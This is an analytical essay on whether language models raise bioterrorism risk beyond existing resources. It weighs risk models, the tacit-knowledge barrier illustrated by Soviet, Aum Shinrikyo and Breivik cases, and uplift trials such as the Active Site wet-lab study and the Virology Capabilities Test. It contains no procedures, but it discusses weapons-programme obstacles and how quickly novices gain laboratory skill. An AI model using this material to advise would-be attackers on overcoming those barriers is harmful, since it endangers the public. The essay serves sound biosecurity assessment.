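N₀ is the number of attempts a year without the model, and p₀ is the chance that each attempt succeeds. N₁ and p₁ are the same quantities with the model available. The number of successful attacks a year that the model adds is N₁p₁ − N₀p₀. This counts all successes equally, although one might kill five people and another millions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore multiplies the number of attempts and the chance of success by the expected harm from each success. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the same three parts.

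The following numbers are invented and are not estimates. Suppose that without the model there are 20 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | n/a |
| Model helps each attacker | 20 | 0.15% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Model only attracts more attackers | 40 | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
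| Model does both | 40 | 0.15% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

If the model raises each attacker's chance of success by half, it adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one per century. If the number of attempts also doubles, the total increase is 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. This is more than the sum of the two separate effects because the new attackers also benefit from the model's help.

The number of people who try therefore matters as much as the help each of them gets, but studies mostly measure the help. Researchers tell trial participants to attempt a task, so a trial can't show whether a chatbot would have led anyone to attempt it.

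The argument from public knowledge is also mainly about the chance of success. If attackers could already find everything an LLM provides, their chance of success with one (p₁) should be close to their chance without one (p₀), but the number of attempts could still rise from N₀ to N₁ because the project now looks easier. Sandbrink had raised this possibility, and 1a3orn asked why LLMs would make biology look easy when YouTube videos, textbooks and hobbyist laboratories had not. Another sceptic, commenting on the essay, wrote that hardly anyone seems to attempt bioterrorism even where it may already be feasible, and expected that to stay true with smarter LLMs.

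People who try only because a chatbot made it look easy would probably also be less capable than those who would have tried anyway. If the 20 extra attackers in the example each had a 0.05% chance of success, the language model would add 0.02 successes a year instead of 0.04. Nobody has good data on any of this. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate overall risk from test results, using a simple risk model based on historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. The paper considers what would follow if AI increased the number of science graduates able to make a pathogen. That number depends on how many people hold such degrees as well as on how good the AI is.

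*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* breaks the chance of success down further, into the product of the chances of completing each stage of an attack. If, to use invented numbers again, 80% of would-be attackers could already find and understand the information they need, perfect guidance would raise that to 100% and multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1.25, assuming it did nothing for the other stages. If only 5% could manage it alone, perfect guidance would multiply the overall chance by 20, although the result may still be tiny if the physical stages are hard enough.

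The argument that the knowledge was already public assumes that people could already use much of it without a language model. That is probably true of trained biologists. It is much less certain for novices, because someone who has never studied the subject may not understand a freely available paper.

### Scattered facts and a personal tutor

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that their participants could have found everything elsewhere. They replied that LLMs make complicated subjects easier to understand and help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, not that they provide "information that is otherwise unattainable". People often ask LLMs for things they could have looked up, because it saves them from reading many pages written for someone else. Gopal and colleagues wrote that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior", so their argument is about how many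 people try as well as how well they do.

A commenter on the essay argued that ChatGPT can be useful even when the information is already public. Someone who wants a custom web application, for example, could spend hours learning to build one from free material online, but asking ChatGPT to do it is much easier.

An LLM can also assemble scattered facts and tailor them to a beginner, as Sandbrink had argued, but the value of this depends on how often the LLM is right. In the Llama experiment, participants wasted considerable time on false statements, and one reported that the papers the models named were often fake. The researchers expected later models to do better, so their reply relied on a forecast as well as their results.

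1a3orn thought that this reply made the experiment irrelevant. Showing that a 2023 model could repeat public information, somewhat less accurately than Google, does little to establish a danger that lies in how easy future models will make things. 1a3orn also argued that if effective web search had arrived only in 2020, researchers could have written the same paragraph about Google, which also saves people from hunting through printed journals. Few readers would then have concluded that governments should ban search engines.

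The comparison with Google is a good one, but it doesn't show that LLMs add no risk. Web search probably did make some crimes easier to plan. Societies accept it because its benefits are enormous and the added harm seems modest. People would have to weigh the benefits and harms again for LLMs, and could reach the same conclusion.

Another commenter, who supported open-source AI, expected "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" to be a losing argument in the long run, because AI was becoming useful for nearly everything. But so are paper and electric lighting, which nobody proposes to restrict, so the commenter wanted evidence that AI helps more with weapons than with other work. Someone else replied that the better comparison is between attackers and defenders, since an LLM that speeds up all biology equally might still be dangerous if one person can release a virus faster than health agencies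 can produce a vaccine.

### When the baseline moves

Under Kapoor and colleagues' definition, a model can be compared with web search or with existing models. These standards now differ greatly because anyone can download a capable open-weight model. The longer such models are available, the more they count as part of what is "already public".

According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), when OpenAI prepared its open-weight model gpt-oss, it put more emphasis than in previous releases on how much the model would increase malicious capability beyond existing technology, because a developer can do little to intervene after releasing a model's weights. The open-weight models it used for comparison were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, all from Chinese developers.

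A more recent case is Beam, the first open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, applies what it calls a marginal risk framework, under which a release should not introduce risk "beyond what is already in the ecosystem". The company compared Beam with 12 other open models. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%, and Beam came first by only 0.3 percentage points. Reflection could therefore say that Beam was much like its competitors, although all 13 models scored well above the 31% reference score for expert biologists.

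Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no university training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. It gave ten of them Beam and the other ten Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each participant had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, using only the assigned model. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert then scored the plans against a list of weighted criteria.

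The Kimi group's mean score was 6.6 and the Beam group's was 0.4. Most of this difference came from one Kimi user, who scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without this person, the Kimi group's mean would have been about 1.1. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so the median in both groups was zero.

The result was not statistically significant, and one outlier can establish little. If one novice in ten could score that highly with either model, about 35% of groups of ten would contain no such person. Reflection described a "slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam, but said it could only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

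Even this cautious conclusion is hard to support fully, because measuring uplift requires a comparison with people who have no LLM, such as those using only the internet, and the trial had no such group. The many zeros do suggest that most novices could not produce a useful plan in five hours with either model, which gives some support to people who doubt that LLMs turn beginners into experts. The score of 56 is harder to interpret. It may reflect an unusually able participant or a lucky session, but if a single success could do enormous harm, the few high scorers matter most, and an average can hide them.

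A comparison with Kimi K3 also can't show whether the risk from open models as a whole is acceptable. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the best model already available. Each developer could fairly call that a small change, but after five such releases the chance would be 61% higher than at the start. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises without anyone detecting it, and notes that AI companies don't share a common baseline. The baseline is also unlikely to fall, because nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

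Reflection's comparison is still relevant to its decision about whether to release Beam, since people who had already downloaded Kimi K3 would still have had it if Beam had been withheld. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it points out that a comparison at the time of release does not establish how much harm could follow, because other people can weaken a model's protections by training it further.

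Measuring against a fixed baseline is one way to track the total increase in risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without LLMs, from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much LLMs add. Against that baseline, five small increases would appear as a 61% rise. In a trial like Reflection's, a third group of participants with no LLM would serve as the baseline.

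## The case that information was never the main barrier

Scholars who study past weapons programmes think information was never what held those programmes back. In their view, success depended on skilled people who practised for years in organisations that let them learn from one another, and documents transfer very little of that skill. This would explain why so few people have managed to do harm with the relevant knowledge, even if much of it has been in libraries for decades.

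Some scholars argue that information was never the main barrier to making biological weapons, which is a stronger claim than saying that the knowledge was already public. If they are right, even perfect instructions would leave a beginner with most of the work still to do.

### What instructions leave out

The missing part is mostly tacit knowledge. The idea owes most to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued in the 1960s that scientists rely on both explicit methods and know-how they absorb through practice and from the traditions of their field. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, also traces the idea to the economist Friedrich von Hayek, who wrote in 1945 about buyers and sellers acting on local knowledge that they often can't fully put into words.

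Olvera (2026), in *Tacit Knowledge*, gives an example of bodily skill, which Sandbrink called somatic knowledge. A written procedure may tell researchers to do something gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment, and experienced people judge this by feel.

Judgement is different because it concerns what to notice and how to respond. In an interview with the podcast Hear This Idea (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentions scientists who say their cells look happy. They can see this but would struggle to tell a newcomer what to look for.

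Sandbrink described communal knowledge as spread among specialists. A team that has worked together for years also knows who can solve which problem and how one person's work affects the next person's. When the team breaks up, its members keep their own skills, but this shared knowledge tends to disappear.

The sociologist Harry Collins, whose work Ben Ouagrham-Gormley builds on, divides tacit knowledge differently. Some of it could be put into words, but people need direct contact to discover what has gone unsaid. Other tacit knowledge can't be put into words because it is unconscious or too complex. The first kind resembles the "weak" tacit knowledge that Sandbrink thought an LLM might partly supply. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the second kind there is and whether an attacker would need it.

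### The American and Soviet programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she concluded that gathering the necessary information and expertise had not guaranteed success. Work organisation, management and the social environment could help or obstruct a programme. She developed the argument in a 2014 book with the same title.

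The clearest example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2026) is a transfer between two Soviet sites. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce it from the documents, and they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, conditions and expertise took three more years of testing. It took five years to achieve production, and the result differed from the original design.

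Other episodes suggest that expertise in ordinary biology did not carry over easily to weapons work. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s and staffed with leading virologists. They needed about five years to learn the work, even with training from people who already did it. American veterans, who had started without such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

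Some former weapons scientists at first understated the difficulty of their old jobs, even though they might be expected to exaggerate it. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian veteran whether terrorists could make a weapon, the veteran first said it would be easy. After going through the whole process stage by stage at her request, the veteran decided it wasn't so simple. Americans reacted the same way. This is interesting evidence, although an expert asked to go through any project in detail will probably describe many difficulties.

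Specialists who reviewed the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) were largely persuaded. Philip Egert connected it to the H5N1 dispute. He pointed out that one of the two contested studies had taken ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and that an eight-page article could not capture what the team had learned. Jacques Hymans called the idea of a lone terrorist producing a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

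Hymans also found a serious gap in the book's argument, which never precisely defines success. Armies want weapons that work predictably and spare their own troops. A group that wanted only to kill many people would not need those properties, so a programme might fail by military standards and still be extremely dangerous. According to Hymans, an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city. In the book's account, the Soviet Union was then still years away from large-scale testing of its anthrax weapon.

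Alexander Montgomery made a different objection, that the Soviet programme was so badly run that its failures are a poor test of what competent people could do with genetic engineering. Lynn Eden asked whether the argument would still hold for the gene-editing tools then arriving. These objections do little to weaken the point about documents, since Stepnogorsk had the documents and still needed the people. But they make it harder to say how much skill a less ambitious attacker would need.

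### Secrecy and small groups

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same kinds of organisational obstacles in South Africa's programme and in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as in a superpower's programme, which suggests that small groups don't avoid them by having less bureaucracy. Secrecy made the obstacles worse, because people who are hiding can't consult outsiders freely, and their leaders have reason to keep them apart so that nobody knows too much.

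Aum had money and members with scientific training, but it failed as an organisation. Egert's review in the 2016 roundtable describes how the cult lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji because of security concerns. It also describes covert programmes that chose people for their loyalty, and leaders who made research decisions out of fear. An AI model that answered the cult's scientific questions would not have changed how it treated its scientists.

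Egert also retells two stories about how terrorists reacted to claims that biological weapons were easy to make. Aum's leader speculated that American statements to this effect might be a trick to lure terrorists into wasting their time. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group became interested because its enemies kept saying that such weapons were simple to produce. If that is true, public warnings may have encouraged attempts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would like governments to emphasise how hard the weapons are to make. Montgomery wondered whether it might be better to let would-be attackers waste their efforts.

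Attacks may also be rare because some of the groups that never made a biological weapon never seriously wanted one. Egert pointed out that terrorist groups weigh time, cost and certainty, and that an unreliable weapon which takes years to develop compares badly with cheaper ones. If so, their record partly reflects motive and is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge stopped them.

### The "de-skilling" story

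In the early 2000s, promoters of synthetic biology predicted that technology would make laboratory expertise unnecessary, a prediction critics call "de-skilling". In the 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley dates such predictions back to the 1980s and treats AI as the latest technology to prompt them. She thinks the people making them repeatedly mistake access to a tool or a recipe for the ability to use it.

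Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and technology who has worked closely with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, similarly attributes the recurring prediction to a "technological frame", in which analysts concentrate on technical factors and neglect the social conditions in which people use a technology. In an article for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, Vogel accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development but calls that possibility "distant". Vogel adds that AI systems work with information people have codified, so they are no use for evaluating the tacit side of weapons work. Vogel was discussing the use of AI to detect secret programmes, but the same limit could apply to an attacker seeking help from AI.

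James Revill and Catherine Jefferson (2014) take a position in between. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, they argue that information and communications technology has helped to partially erode some aspects of tacit knowledge. A video can show a movement that a written method only names, and an online forum can put a beginner in touch with someone who has made the same mistake. But they also warn that analysts who neglect tacit knowledge will misunderstand the difficulties weapons programmes faced and get a distorted picture of the threat.

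LLMs might further erode the barrier of tacit knowledge in a way that forums could not. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study of knowledge management, found that LLMs could learn from experts' decisions and describe the knowledge behind them in words that helped novices. Older methods relied on experts to explain their own reasoning, which they often do badly. If an LLM can work out an unstated rule from experts' choices, more judgement may be transferable than Polanyi's followers assumed. The study was about decisions, however, and a good description of a decision doesn't give anyone manual skill.

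In the 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds to the claim that AI can supply tacit knowledge directly. She argues that people who make this claim define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of laboratory tips that someone could write down. She accepts that such tips exist. But AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert would miss, and even flawless instructions don't provide the skill to carry them out or adjust them to a particular laboratory. Experts can make better use of AI's advice, but they still have to test it.

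She also objects that most assessments stop at the first stage. Turning a laboratory agent into a weapon takes further stages, each requiring different expertise. This is a good objection to anyone who infers a finished weapon from a chatbot's answer. It is weaker if the feared outcome is an outbreak that spreads from person to person, for much the same reason that Hymans gave about military standards.

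### Two replies

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, that safety assessments underestimate the danger because these assessments assume an attacker needs tacit knowledge and rely on poor benchmarks. Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only while nobody can easily put it into words. They break supposedly tacit skill down into separate capabilities and ask whether a model can give guidance on each.

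Brent and McKelvey's historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training and no teacher, and relied heavily on the internet. Brent and McKelvey consider building the bomb more complex than the manipulations involved in working with animal viruses. They also talked with three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on producing a known virus.

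The Breivik case is probably the stronger part of the argument, but it doesn't quite show that tacit knowledge is unnecessary. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* recounts that Breivik's notes describe repeated troubleshooting and choices that depended on circumstances, so written instructions were not enough. Breivik seems to have acquired the missing skill through practice. That counts against Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that such skill passes mainly through long periods of working side by side, since a determined person may be able to teach themselves.

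Breivik's bomb is a single case, and a chemical one, so it has the same weakness as the comparison with home-made guns. Since he built it without an LLM, the case fits the argument that the knowledge was already public at least as well as it fits a warning about AI.

The conversations with AI models have a different weakness. They could reveal only what the models put into words, not what they left out, and by Brent and McKelvey's own definition, anything put into words was not tacit, or had stopped being so. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* asks whether AI lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy". More conversations of this kind would not answer that question, even with newer models, which are much more capable than those of 2024 and would presumably give better guidance.

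SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, published a more practical reply in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They complain that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ enormously in how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
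|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but they argue that the simplest routes to serious harm don't require it. Basic laboratory skill is common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Jia and colleagues conclude that it is unwise to count on attackers being inexperienced.

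These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, proper equipment and no reason to hide, and a biology degree takes years. Learning alone and in secret would presumably be slower. The first row of the table accounts for a lack of supervision, although the table's figures are experienced scientists' estimates rather than measurements.

The two sides are closer than the title of the SecureBio essay suggests. Stepnogorsk's long delay came largely from adapting a procedure to local conditions, and the SecureBio table also lists that skill as taking months to years. The two sides disagree about whether a dangerous project has to involve it. Jia and colleagues think the easiest projects don't, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks work with living organisms always does. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because defending the SecureBio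 position publicly in detail would mean publishing the easiest route.

Readers of Olvera's essay had a similar dispute. One commenter who had worked with DNA thought the essay slightly exaggerated the skill involved, arguing that basic coordination and first-year university knowledge are enough for most tasks, and blamed Aum's failure on freakish incompetence. If Aum was unusually incompetent, its failure is weak evidence of what the next group could do, even though the case appears in nearly every account of bioterrorism.

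### An adviser that answers questions

None of the programmes in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book had anything like an LLM. Their staff could read documents and ask colleagues questions. An LLM is somewhere between a document and a colleague, so the historical record has evidence about both but no direct evidence about LLMs.

Stepnogorsk comes closest to a test. When the documents failed, the facility brought in people who could answer questions, watch the work, correct mistakes and demonstrate what to do. An LLM can answer questions and, with a camera, may be able to do some of the watching and correcting. Olvera notes that AI systems can already give real-time video feedback on laboratory work. But the visitors also had knowledge from working on the same weapon before, and that knowledge may never have been in any text an LLM could learn from.

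Even with the designers visiting in person, Stepnogorsk needed three more years of experiments. A chatbot probably could not have eliminated that work either. This is good evidence for the sceptics, although the facility was trying to meet military requirements, and a less demanding project might have needed much less adaptation.

The need for secrecy may weaken this case, as Sandbrink's point that large groups are hard to coordinate in secret suggests. A chatbot that gives private advice, and that nobody has to recruit or trust, would ease one of the constraints that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important, although many commercial chatbots keep records and refuse some requests.

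Sandbrink suggested that laboratory robots might also make manual skill less necessary. Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, asks how automation and more interactive teaching might affect the old barriers. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, experts must calibrate automated laboratories for each new task, so these laboratories are of limited use to a novice.

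### Does a correct answer transfer a skill?

AI developers already test their models on what they call tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions the company wrote with Gryphon Scientific. Some are meant to be answerable only by people who work in the field or can track down someone who does. Others concern problems that only someone who has tried the procedure would know how to fix. None of the models tested beat the experts' consensus score of 80%, but all beat 63%, the score OpenAI gives for an 80th-percentile PhD expert.

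Questions like these are a better test than textbook questions because the answers are hard to look up. But the questions are multiple-choice, so somebody has already put the correct answers into words. The test therefore covers only the tacit knowledge that people can put into words but usually don't. It can't measure bodily skill or what a team knows collectively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rightly says only that AI systems can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge.

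Other publications go further. The title of AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* is based on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which several models outperformed most human virologists on troubleshooting questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* suggests that LLMs may be materially lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", and cites Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on the importance of that barrier. That study used only computer-based tasks, so it could not show that novices could do the physical work.

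An LLM that scores well on troubleshooting questions is like a brilliant mechanic giving advice by telephone. The caller has to notice that the engine sounds wrong, describe the noise accurately, recognise when the advice doesn't fit, and then do the repair. A written exam measures only the mechanic's knowledge. The LLM's score likewise doesn't measure what a novice in a laboratory can do, and the novice may not even notice that something has gone wrong.

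Helping a novice finish one task may be enough to make AI dangerous, even if the novice couldn't repeat the task alone. Sceptics sometimes write as if AI would first have to turn the novice into an expert. Written tests can't measure whether a novice could finish the task with an AI assistant.

The 2026 article recommends watching scientists who use AI in their experiments to see what they can do with it and where they get stuck. This would be useful, but it would mostly show how AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. To find out whether it helps novices, researchers have to test them in a laboratory, as at least one trial has done.

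## Whether models help novices more than the internet does

The first studies to compare LLMs with the internet asked people to write plans, which is quicker and safer than asking them to do laboratory work. In a RAND study published in January 2024, Mouton and colleagues asked 36 people with varying experience to plan a hypothetical biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Plans made with one chatbot scored slightly higher than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbots were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the study is weak evidence about what information the underlying models contained.

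Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but these differences weren't significant either. If anything, the experts gained more than the students, although people mostly worry about beginners.

Planning studies with newer models have found much larger effects. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants using Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. Better models probably explain much of the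 change since 2024, but the lack of safeguards would have contributed too.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported a similar result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with LLMs had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that they succeeded 4.7 times as often. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% of the LLM group did.

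### The Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers have also tested models without a human user. In 2025, Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions, some with images, about practical problems that virologists run into in the laboratory. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements, and less often with more.

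Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, even though they had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use anything except LLMs and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

The test measures how well a model troubleshoots a problem that an expert has already described, so it doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

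### Early laboratory pilots

Two small experiments tested this with real laboratory work. In one, run in 2024, Anthropic gave eight people some basic tasks, with or without Claude, and saw no sign that Claude helped. The people with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think. The result fits the estimate by Jia and colleagues that people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but it is weak evidence about harder work.

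In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees to attempt a common, harmless three-day procedure. None had done this kind of work before. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, groups this small would show a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

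The results after a second attempt are unclear. The paper gives a total of three successes in the internet group, but reports only one success at the first attempt and one more at the second. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than unaided novices would have achieved.

The pilot is more useful for its observations. While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio, but it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

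AISI also reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an LLM, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and mentions no comparison group for this finding. Motivated people may ask more questions and work harder, so this link doesn't show that the LLM caused their success.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger experiment by Active Site, an American research nonprofit. The experiment's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, lists among the trial's advisers Kathleen Vogel, one of the scholars who doubt that technology removes the need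 for laboratory expertise.

The trial had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use both LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

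Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked LLMs for the other group. Four people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent much of the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless stand-in and provided a fully equipped laboratory. They told participants what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

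Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people in the LLM group and five in the internet group completed all three.

| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Additional task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

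The clearest sign of a benefit was in the first core task. The LLM group's success rate was about 14 percentage points higher, which narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the group finished about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with LLMs succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. This difference was significant, but it calls for some caution because the researchers tested several outcomes and the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

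Hong and colleagues also note that more than half of the internet group succeeded at this task, although people had expected it to depend heavily on tacit knowledge that trainees normally learn from a mentor. Videos and repeated attempts were apparently enough for many beginners.

The LLM group also got further through the tasks it did not finish. It had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and a group that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that LLMs helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

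After the trial, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that LLMs would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This analysis is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, but it uses much more of the data than the main outcome does. It suggests that LLMs probably helped a little, though they may have made no difference or lowered the success rate somewhat.

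### Why so few completions leave the result open

Only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence. If two more people with LLMs had finished, their group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with LLMs reducing the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

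The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the sequence. Far fewer people finished, and the researchers calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if LLMs had doubled the odds of success. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

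Active Site attributes the low rate to the way the chances of success on the separate tasks multiply. Multiplying the success rates in the table gives about 2% for the LLM group (one or two people) and 1.2% for the internet group (about one person), but four people in the LLM group and five in the internet group finished. Participants who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at the others, partly because they had to complete one core task before attempting another. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on a few unusually capable people and on how many of them happened to be in each group.

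The result is still evidence against a very large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 forecasters who predicted the outcome. Their median predictions were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group, or about 21 people with LLMs, would complete the sequence.

The 17 virologists in the survey were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. Like the former weapons scientists who at first called their old work easy, they may have forgotten how much they once had to learn. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of correct predictions, were the most accurate group and expected 8% and 16%.

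The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. After they saw the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems reasonable, because the trial made a very large benefit less likely but could not rule out a moderate one.

### A large gain at the computer

LLMs helped novices much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which used only computer-based tasks. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written questions, sometimes with LLMs and sometimes with the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each under one of those conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

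In the paper, accuracy was about 5% for novices without LLMs and just over 17% for those with them, which is about three and a half times as high. The benefit was large, though novices with LLMs still got most answers wrong. The paper's figure of 4.16 times "more accurate" is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), not a ratio of the two accuracy rates.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5% with the internet alone and 28% with LLMs, while the experts averaged 22%. Novices with LLMs also beat the experts on two of the three other tests with expert scores.

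Models from the same period helped novices a lot at the computer but little in the laboratory. One reason is that a written test requires only correct answers, so a novice can do well by submitting the model's. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, the best model scored 61% alone, compared with 42% for novices with LLMs, so many of those novices would have done better by copying the model's answers.

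The need for manual skill can't fully explain why LLMs helped less in the laboratory than on the tests. If success requires both correct advice and manual skill, an LLM that triples the chance of getting correct advice should still triple the chance of success, even if it has no effect on manual skill. Since the benefit shrank, either the internet group must have caught up on information or the LLMs must have given worse advice in the laboratory.

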